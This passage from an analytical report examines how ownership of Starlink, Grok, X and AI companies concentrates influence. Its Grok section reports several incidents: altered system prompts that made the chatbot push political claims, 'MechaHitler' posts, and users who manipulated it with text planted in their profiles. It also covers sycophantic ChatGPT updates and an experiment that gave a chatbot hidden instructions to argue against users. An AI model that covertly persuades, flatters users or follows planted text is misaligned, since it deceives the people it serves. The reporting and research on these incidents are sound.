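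Brazil's dispute with X in 2024 is the clearest case of a conflict in one layer spreading to another. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court ordered X to suspend certain accounts, many belonging to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. X resisted, accumulated more than $3 million in fines and closed its Brazilian office, leaving the court with nobody in the country to hold responsible.

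On 29 August, Moraes froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to make it cover X's fines. The order also applied to Starlink's vehicles, vessels and aircraft, according to a later court document, the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 1188 / DF* (2024). He reasoned that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" and were jointly liable (Correio Braziliense, 2024). The next day he ordered internet providers to block X.

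Starlink then tried to use its position as an internet provider, informally telling the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, that it would not block X until the court released its assets. It also offered Brazilians free internet access, according to GZERO Media. For a few days, Starlink kept X, another Musk company, available in defiance of the court. On 3 September it backed down and blocked X while continuing to challenge the orders.

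Starlink's position was weak because it had much to lose in Brazil: more than 250,000 customers, contracts with the armed forces and electoral courts, and 23 ground stations. An Anatel board member said the regulator could eventually have seized equipment from those stations, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. Starlink's resistance could not have kept X open for most Brazilians anyway, because they used other internet providers.

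The court collected R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts. Congresso em Foco reports that R$11.07 million came from Starlink and R$7.28 million from X, so the satellite business paid 60% of the social network's fines. Moraes then released the accounts, but Brazilians regained access to X only in October, after it had complied with the court's orders and paid further fines.

Shared ownership thus gave leverage to the state as well as to the company. X had largely left Brazil, but Starlink had money, equipment and customers there. Collecting one company's fines from another weakens the rule of law, however, and some Brazilian legal experts objected at the time that X and SpaceX were separate companies with different shareholders. SpaceX's other investors had no say over X but bore part of its fines.

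X and Starlink now have the same parent company, SpaceX, which weakens that objection. Their local subsidiaries may still be legally separate, but SpaceX can less easily claim that a dispute over X or Grok doesn't involve it. Vertical integration exposes more of a company's assets to the government of any country where it has a substantial business, but Iran had no such assets to freeze.

Other countries may not be able to repeat Brazil's success. If Anatel had shut Starlink down, it would have hurt both the company and those Brazilian customers who had no other internet service. A government whose clinics or soldiers depend heavily on Starlink would have to weigh that kind of harm before acting.

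### Who could replace Starlink

In most cities, a Starlink customer can switch to fibre or a mobile network. Where neither exists, the main alternatives are other low-orbit satellites, which are close enough to Earth for fast connections. The table gives rounded figures for early 2026, before Starlink grew to more than 11,000 satellites.

| Network | Main backers | Satellites in orbit | Planned size or next step |
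|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX | 9,600 | Still expanding |
| Amazon Leo | Amazon | 210 | About 3,200 |
| OneWeb | Eutelsat, whose shareholders include the French and British governments | 650 | Replacing older satellites |
| IRIS² | European Union and a group of satellite companies | None | About 290, with full service expected around 2030 |
| Guowang | Chinese state | 150 | About 13,000 |
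| Qianfan | Company backed by the city of Shanghai | 110 | Up to about 15,000 |

OneWeb is the strongest existing substitute for Starlink. Its satellites orbit higher, so it can cover almost the whole world with far fewer of them. It can serve a government office or a ship, but it has much less total capacity than Starlink, and its terminals cost more. In April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 terminals connected to Eutelsat's network, but had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals.

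Amazon has the money and customers to become a serious competitor, but it needs many more satellites before it can offer dependable service everywhere. Amazon and OneWeb have both bought launches from SpaceX, so they have relied on Starlink's owner to reach orbit. IRIS² is meant to give European governments a network they control, but they cannot use it in a crisis this decade unless it opens early. Meduza reported in February that launch delays made it unlikely Qianfan would provide global coverage by 2027.

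A second network would reduce SpaceX's power even if its owner were no more trustworthy than SpaceX, because users could switch or keep both. Governments could still interfere with users' access. In 2022 Russia refused to launch a batch of OneWeb satellites unless the British government gave up its stake in the company, and the satellites never flew. A country that moved from Starlink to a Chinese state network would depend directly on the Chinese government instead of on SpaceX and the US government.

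For now, several groups have no good alternative to Starlink, including communities beyond the reach of cables and phone masts, Iranians during a near-total shutdown, and Ukrainian units that steer large numbers of moving drones by live video. An army can prepare for a cutoff by keeping some systems that work without Starlink, as at least one Ukrainian drone battalion has done, but a village clinic is less likely to have the money for a second connection.

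### Could the network favour its owner's AI?

There is no public evidence that SpaceX has used Starlink to disadvantage a competing AI model. The cases above concern military use, sanctions, protests and the blocking of X. In Brazil, Starlink resisted an order to block X, another Musk company, but that differs from slowing down X's competitors.

Such favouritism is technically possible. Encryption hides what a customer asks a chatbot, but an internet provider can usually tell which company's servers the traffic is going to. The provider could therefore slow a rival's traffic, or exempt its own chatbot from a data limit. Slowing would have little effect on an ordinary text conversation, because the answer uses less data than a small photograph. It would matter more for live voice, video or an AI agent that sends many screenshots.

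Users could hide the destination of their traffic from their internet provider with a virtual private network (VPN). The European Union and Brazil generally require providers to treat traffic equally, but in the United States a federal appeals court struck down similar national rules in January 2025. SpaceX also has a commercial reason to treat traffic equally, because Google and Anthropic rent its data centres and customers in cities could switch provider.

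A more realistic way for SpaceX to favour Grok would be to include a subscription with Starlink, set it up in the app customers already use and charge nothing extra for a year. Many customers would welcome that, and those who preferred Claude or Gemini could still reach them. But a remote school with one internet provider and a small budget might never pay for a competing model, so SpaceX could gain a customer for its AI without blocking its competitors.

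## Models and applications: shaping what people see and decide

A school that uses only Grok gets all its AI answers from one company. That company can influence the answers at several points, from the text it trains the model on to the button that opens the app.

### Where an owner can steer the answers

Leaving a newspaper out of a model's training data, or giving a forum extra weight, can change how the model describes the world. Outsiders rarely see this data. They can measure a slant by asking the finished model thousands of questions, but they can't easily tell whether the developer intended it or it came from what happens to be on the web.

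Later training, which rewards some kinds of answer over others, is just as hard to inspect but quicker to change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update, explaining that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. The fault was easy to notice because it affected the tone of so many conversations. A slant on a single trade policy could last much longer because it would affect fewer of them.

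An engineer can rewrite an app's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, in minutes without retraining the model. Users can sometimes get a model to output its instructions, and some companies publish them, but readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

Many chatbots also search the web or a social network before they answer, and the owner decides which sources they can search. Outsiders can check this more easily because the answers usually list their sources. A slant can still arise unintentionally. During Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all five recommended the Japanese Communist Party to profiles with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this to the sources the models could reach. The three companies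 compete with each other, so they are unlikely to have planned the same slant.

A company that makes a phone or runs a search engine or social network also chooses which AI assistant its users see first. Anyone can see which assistant it chose, but not how much that choice affects what people believe.

Regular testing can reveal sudden changes in a model's answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes testing 12 models on more than 12,000 questions almost daily for about four months. Such a record can show that answers changed after an update, but it rarely shows who wanted the change. It can also miss answers that a chatbot tailors to one user.

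### What happened to Grok

Grok's problems are unusually well documented, partly because it answers people in public on X. In February 2025 users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, review every change and set up round-the-clock monitoring. But heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how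 an unauthorised person got access or why nobody noticed at first.

A worse failure followed less than eight weeks later. On the night of 7 July, an update brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted X users' posts, according to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the code. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress then asked what checks xAI had actually introduced after May.

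That same month, the software developer Simon Willison found that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Willison thought this was probably unintended. There is also no public evidence that Musk ordered the May or July changes. Still, the incidents show that one person with access, or one careless update, can change a widely used chatbot's answers within hours.

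X provides Grok with posts to search and with users who spot its mistakes. In July 2025 xAI credited X's "millions of users" with helping it update the model quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The connection also lets strangers manipulate Grok. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users got it to post offensive messages by planting text in their X profiles.

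### Which candidates the models choose

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races. It asked three times per race and required a single name. When the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, about a quarter of each model's answers, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026). GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

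The researchers then switched off web search for 30 races. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races. In Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Parikh concludes that GPT's preference was largely in the model, while Grok's came mostly from what it searched for and found. With search on, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%. The researchers also found that a Grok request contained about 1,240 tokens of extra text that they could neither see nor remove.

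According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps refused the same question, which partly supports the objection, but Parikh later got the apps to answer with simple changes of wording.

A separate audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), covers 160 people who asked ChatGPT election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly recommended a candidate. These preliminary results suggest that ChatGPT tells people slightly more of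 what they already believe, which is different from promoting its owner's views.

Other tests can give the opposite result. Vetto, which evaluates models, ranked an older version, Grok 4.3, first for neutrality in long conversations, with a pass rate of 72% compared with 34% for GPT-5.5. A model's apparent politics can depend heavily on the version, the question and whether the model can search.

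### How far chatbots change minds

Chatbots can be very persuasive when someone agrees to a conversation about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Some talked to a model and others to a human persuader, such as a professional canvasser or a champion debater who could earn a cash bonus. The models changed more minds than any of the human groups.

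Most of the effect wore off. Among the people the researchers surveyed again after a median of ten months, the shift in opinion from talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the shift from talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of AI's effect on opinions remained after one month.

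The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so users depend heavily on the model's owner to keep its claims accurate. The owner can also decide which positions the model will argue for.

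*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so changes in surveyed opinion are a poor guide to how votes will change.

These experiments asked people to have a conversation that most would never start themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to secret manipulation by a chatbot's owner. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest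 used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points. The estimate for the hidden campaign is one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

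The hidden campaign did poorly partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to users' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%. Even people who encountered the argument changed their views little, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment.

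A company that owns both a chatbot and a social network could show people a subject much more often than the researchers did, and then answer their questions about it. None of these experiments tested that combination. Velez and colleagues also used only mild instructions, on one issue, with people who knew they were in a study. A company willing to retrain its model might have a larger effect, though users and auditors would also have more to notice.

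### What a social network's feed can do

The best evidence about X comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, though their party loyalties did not change.

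Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. The researchers measured opinions only at the end of the seven weeks, so they did not directly measure how long the shift lasted. The result also does not show that Musk designed the algorithm to favour conservatives. An earlier study found that Twitter's feed already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before he bought the company.

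In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of X users themselves for a week, moving hostile political posts up or down. The 1,256 people who completed the experiment warmed towards the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale when they saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more. Their anger and sadness also changed, but these changes had faded by the final survey.

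Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five friendlier ranking systems on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The systems reduced partisan hostility by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and the study found no effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. The researchers could not change the mobile apps, so a platform that re-ranked everything might have a larger effect.

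None of these experiments measured the result of an election. Most changed what a few thousand people saw while everyone else's information stayed the same. If a platform changed its feed for everyone, politicians and journalists would adapt what they posted, and users would influence one another, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Opponents would also campaign against the change.

Small effects could still decide a close race, but only if they reached enough voters. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The evidence gives little support to the fear that a model's owner could swing a national election with one hidden instruction. There is much less evidence about the combined effect of years of steering through a feed, a search tool and a model.

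### Dependence without persuasion

A model can affect people who never use it. Suppose a benefits office uses one to check 50,000 applications a year and flag those with missing documents. An update makes the checks stricter for irregular incomes, raising the share of applications flagged from 10% to 12%. Another 1,000 people a year then wait longer for their money, although no official chose to make the checks stricter.

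An office can't easily switch from one chatbot to another. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, explains that organisations adapt their data, working routines, security procedures and staff training to one supplier's products. If they move, they have to repeat much of that work. A company that uses a model to answer customers or write software has the same problem, so if the supplier raises its prices, paying them may cost less than leaving.

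Marciniak's list of things that make dependence dangerous includes a lack of substitutes, a lack of effective review and opaque decisions. Opacity is a particular problem with models, because an official with the power to reject an update first has to notice what it did. Buying several models may not reduce dependence much if they all run on the same company's cloud.

These costs can change. Developers regularly retire old models, so a careful office has to test replacements even if it stays with the same supplier. It can test a competitor's model on the same cases, provided it has kept its own records and test results.

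### Can users simply switch?

A person can switch chatbots in minutes and take some of their personal history with them. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences written by their usual chatbot. People can also compare models. Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of the races in Convovo's test, so a voter who asked both would soon have seen that at least one was unreliable.

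Many people don't look for alternatives, though. Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants were using X's default feed, even though the other feed was only a tab away. Some of them may have preferred it, and a quarter of participants had chosen differently. Still, defaults are valuable enough that Google spent more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on other companies' phones and browsers, where users could have changed it in the settings.

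Switching models also doesn't help if the steering happens in the app. In October 2026, Musk said that SpaceX's Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). This gives users access to better models and makes them less dependent on Grok itself. But SpaceX still owns the app and can write hidden instructions for any model in it. The chatbot built by Velez and colleagues let users choose between DeepSeek and Claude, but the platform gave either model hidden instructions to argue with them.

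## Voting shares: how one person can control every layer

Managers at SpaceX decide what hidden instructions Grok Bot sends, which rivals can rent Colossus and where Starlink works. These decisions concern different layers, but the managers all answer to one board of directors. Whoever has most of the votes for that board can control every layer, even without owning most of the company.

### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

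Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder's shares carry ten votes each, and everyone else's carry one. If the founder holds 91 shares, they have 910 votes. The other 909 shares have 909 votes, so the founder wins every vote while owning 9.1% of the company.

More generally, let *f* be the founder's fraction of all shares and *n* the number of votes on each of the founder's shares. The founder has a majority if

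**n × f > 1 − f, or f > 1 / (n + 1)**

If every share carries one vote, a founder needs just over half the company to hold a majority of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the threshold falls to about 9.1%, and with 20 votes it is about 4.8%. A founder who starts with half the company and ten votes per share can therefore sell four-fifths of their holding and stay in control.

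Shares with no votes lower the threshold further. If a fraction *z* of the company's shares carries no votes, the founder needs only (1 − z) / (n + 1) of all shares. When half the shares are non-voting and each of the founder's shares carries ten votes, the threshold is 4.5%. All these thresholds assume that every other voting share votes against the founder. In practice many shareholders don't vote, so a founder can often win with less.

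### How many votes Musk has

SpaceX sells the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while its insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus of 3 June, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares before the listing. That gave him 56.5 billion of 66.5 billion votes, or 85.1%.

Other figures for his votes have circulated, mostly because they count different shares:

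| Musk's votes | Where the figure appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Press reports in April and May | Probably his holdings before the listing, without unearned awards |
| 85.1% | Table in the 3 June prospectus | Before the listing, with unearned awards and options |
| 84.4% | The same table | The same holdings after the listing |
| 82.4% | Cover of the same prospectus | After the listing, with unearned awards but without options |
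| 82.3% | The same cover | As above, if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares on offer |

The lowest figure for Musk's voting share, 79%, comes from reports such as The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), which put his equity at about 42%. Early in 2026, the board awarded him 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned but can already vote. The June prospectus implies that, excluding those shares and his options to buy 350 million more, he had 78.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the equity before the listing. These percentages closely match the early reports, which suggests that the reports left the awards out.

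The prospectus cover and table differ partly because only the table includes the options and partly because they use share counts from different dates. SpaceX had left the post-listing percentages blank in its 1 June version. The final prospectus kept the cover's figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), and SpaceX later announced that the banks had bought all the extra shares. The best figure for the day of the listing is therefore 82.3%.

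Musk's share of the votes has probably risen since then. When other insiders sell Class B shares, the shares normally become Class A and lose nine of their ten votes. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares in mid-October. If Musk's holdings had not changed since June, he would have had 86% of the votes. He had agreed not to sell shares for 366 days after the listing, so a large fall in his holdings is unlikely.

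Most of the unearned shares depend on conditions that may never be met. Musk earns one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. The other 302 million have their own market-value targets and also require data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. Yet if Musk sold all his other shares, the unearned ones would still give him 49% of the votes, based on the October share counts.

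### The protections beyond the ten votes

Musk could keep control of SpaceX's board with far less than 9.1% of the company. Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B shares exist. That is five seats on the eight-member board described in the prospectus. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

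Musk needs only a majority of the Class B shares to choose those five directors. If his holdings had not changed since June, other people owned about 115 million Class B shares in October. He could therefore control the board with slightly more than 115 million Class B shares, or less than 1% of the company. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, so outsiders cannot easily dilute his control. He can also pass Class B shares to relatives and some trusts without losing the extra votes.

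Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so the other directors cannot remove him, and neither can ordinary shareholders, even unanimously. As long as he holds most of the Class B shares, he can lose these positions only by his own vote or by resigning.

SpaceX is also a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed, which means that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. This status exempts SpaceX from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and only independent directors on its pay and nominations committees. The audit committee must still be independent, and the exemption ends if Musk's share of those votes falls to half or below. The Class B directors and the limits on his removal don't depend on controlled-company status.

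Under the June prospectus, shareholders who believe the directors have broken the law must normally go to the Texas Business Court. If a court with authority over the dispute refuses in a final judgment to transfer it there, the case goes to binding arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide it. A court can then review their decision for legal errors. If courts find the arbitration rule unenforceable, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’*, reports instead that shareholders must take all claims to arbitration.

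Whichever route a case takes, shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring a class action or combine their claims unless SpaceX agrees. If 10,000 people each lost $1,000 because of a false statement, their losses would total $10 million, but few would pay a lawyer to recover $1,000. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that the rules could discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive, and that a court might refuse to enforce some of them.

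Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Any money they win goes to the company. SpaceX uses an option in Texas law to limit these suits to shareholders or groups with at least 3% of all shares, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price of $135. The prospectus shows that funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, held about 3.8%, although Tully suggests that only Musk would own enough. Other investors could pool their shares, but assembling $53 billion worth would be very hard.

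A group that reached 3% would still have to prove more than ordinary carelessness to win. Ervine (2026) notes in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that Texas law protects directors and officers unless the claimant proves fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

Proposing a resolution is easier, but its backers must still have held $1 million worth, or 3%, of the voting shares for six months, and must ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Shareholders other than Musk together have less than a fifth of the votes, so nobody can meet the last condition without asking him.

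A clause in SpaceX's charter can also affect which layers the company will own. SpaceX gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to its directors, unless a director receives one solely in that role. If someone offered Musk a promising chip company, he could often buy it through another of his companies without first offering it to SpaceX.

### Who controls the other AI companies

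The other large AI companies range from single-founder control to one vote per share. The figures for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon are from 2025.

| Company | Who elects most directors | Votes held by founders |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | 82% at the listing, probably 86% by October 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Slightly over half |
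| Anthropic | A trust | 50.1% on most other matters |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | No controlling stake |
| Amazon | All shareholders, one vote per share | Under 10% |
| Microsoft | All shareholders, one vote per share | Very few |

Meta fits the simple formula almost exactly. Zuckerberg's shares, with ten votes each, made up just under 14% of the company and gave him 61% of the votes. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Meta had created a new class of stock after he told directors he might leave California, where he could lose billions to a wealth tax.

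Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, with one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. It can pay employees or buy companies with non-voting shares without reducing the voting majority held by its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. But Page and Brin have to agree to use that majority, because neither has one alone.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026.

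The seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. They jointly own Founder LLC, and *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that it holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. This goes further than giving founders ten votes per share, because their majority doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that control. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in Founder LLC stays below three for 90 days.

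Investors were willing to buy into Anthropic on these terms. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company estimated it would keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale. The buyers in those sales cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

It is less clear how far the trust can restrain the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust is not publicly known to have blocked anything the founders wanted. Unlike SpaceX's structure, it does at least separate the power to choose most directors from the founders' votes.

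At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. This power comes from special rights rather than the size of its equity stake, which was about 26% when the company restructured in October 2025, compared with about 27% for Microsoft. No founder has a comparable right. However, largely the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation is a weaker check than a fully separate owner would be.

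### Has dispersed ownership restrained AI decisions?

Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, and their largest owners include index-fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. There is no sign in Amazon's spending that dispersed ownership makes it more cautious about AI than Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold voting control. In 2025, Amazon put about $130 billion into data centres, warehouses and other capital projects, compared with $91 billion at Alphabet and $72 billion at Meta. The comparison is rough because Amazon's figure includes its delivery business.

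Shareholders have rarely forced changes in how these companies develop AI. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for the company to report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation. Even a majority would not have bound the board, because such proposals are usually advisory.

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal for the company to invest in xAI, then a separate company controlled by Musk. About 1.06 billion shares voted for it and 916 million against, but it failed because Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against. Two months later Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway.

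Tesla's shareholders had more power over the proposed merger with SpaceX. Chittum (2026), in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*, identified them as the main obstacle. Any deal needed approval from more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Even with Musk's roughly 20%, it would have needed about three-eighths of the remaining shares, and unvoted shares would have counted against it.

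*SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) reports an estimate that Musk would have held 56% of the votes in the merged company. He needs other shareholders' votes at Tesla, but would not have needed them after the merger. The talks collapsed before any vote, partly over the valuation. The need to win over independent shareholders probably strengthened the position of Tesla's negotiators, but they were protecting the price of Tesla's shares.

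Investors without a controlling vote can also exert pressure. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 while it was spending heavily on virtual reality. After an investor publicly urged cuts, Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people. Investors got cuts elsewhere, but he kept the project they disliked most, the virtual-reality division, which lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

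Formal control can fail too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which answered to no shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run an AI company without staff. Musk also depends on engineers who can leave, though SpaceX's board could not dismiss him without his consent.

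### The case for founder control

Founders often want control because some projects lose money for years before they work. In 2013 Musk told SpaceX employees that he did not want to list the company until its system for travelling to Mars was in place, because he thought public investors would focus on short-term results. With Class B shares he could raise $75 billion from the public well before then and still decide how long to keep spending on Starship or orbital data centres.

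The argument is reasonable, but a founder can get patient investors without extra votes. Amazon made little or no profit for much of its first two decades as a public company while Jeff Bezos spent on warehouses and cloud computing. Shareholders had the votes to stop him but did not, because they believed in the plan. Extra votes matter most after investors have lost confidence in the founder, rightly or wrongly.

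AI companies have another reason to limit investors' power. Suppose a developer finds that its new model helps users make dangerous weapons, and fixing the problem will delay a profitable release by six months. Investors might press for an earlier release, especially if a competitor is about to launch. A founder with a secure voting majority, or a trust with no financial stake, can delay the release despite that pressure.

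In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers give a similar reason for the trust. They write that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, while the companies developing it faced few limits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the founders' share could protect long-term research from investors, but points out that it also leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group.

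The founders' votes protect a safety mission only as long as the founders support it. The same majority that lets a founder delay an unsafe model would also let them release one over everyone else's objections. Giving some power to an independent body protects the mission better than the founders' votes alone, provided that body is willing to use that power.

### The case against

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two legal scholars, argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control becomes harder to justify with time. A founder who was the best leader when the company went public may no longer be 20 years later, after both the technology and the founder have changed. Founders also tend to sell shares as they get older, so they lose less money when they make mistakes.

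A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when other shares carry one, can keep a majority of the votes while bearing only about $91 million of a $1 billion loss. The founder still comes out ahead on a project that loses the company $1 billion if it brings them more than $91 million in some other way, perhaps by helping another of their businesses, even though the other shareholders lose about $909 million.

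Musk owned about 39% of SpaceX in October, not counting shares he has not earned. That gives him a strong financial reason to avoid large losses, so on this point he is less worrying than a founder with 10%. But SpaceX's charter doesn't require him to keep a stake that large. Bebchuk and Kastiel's first objection also applies in full, because his special votes have no expiry date.

Large pension funds objected to SpaceX's terms before the listing. In a letter that Tully describes, the Californian public employees' fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State called the structure the most "management-favorable" ever brought to American markets at such a scale. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of funds with about $5.2 trillion in assets, asked SpaceX in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) to adopt one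 vote per share, keep shareholders' access to the courts and appoint a more independent board. The letter says the listing would raise Musk's share of the votes to 88.4%, which is almost certainly a slip for 84.4%, since selling new shares to the public reduces his percentage.

SpaceX went ahead without making these changes, and investors bought the shares. A defender can fairly say that the prospectus disclosed the terms and nobody had to buy. That argument is weaker for people whose pension fund tracks an index, because the fund may have to buy shares in any company the index adds.

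### How dual-class companies perform

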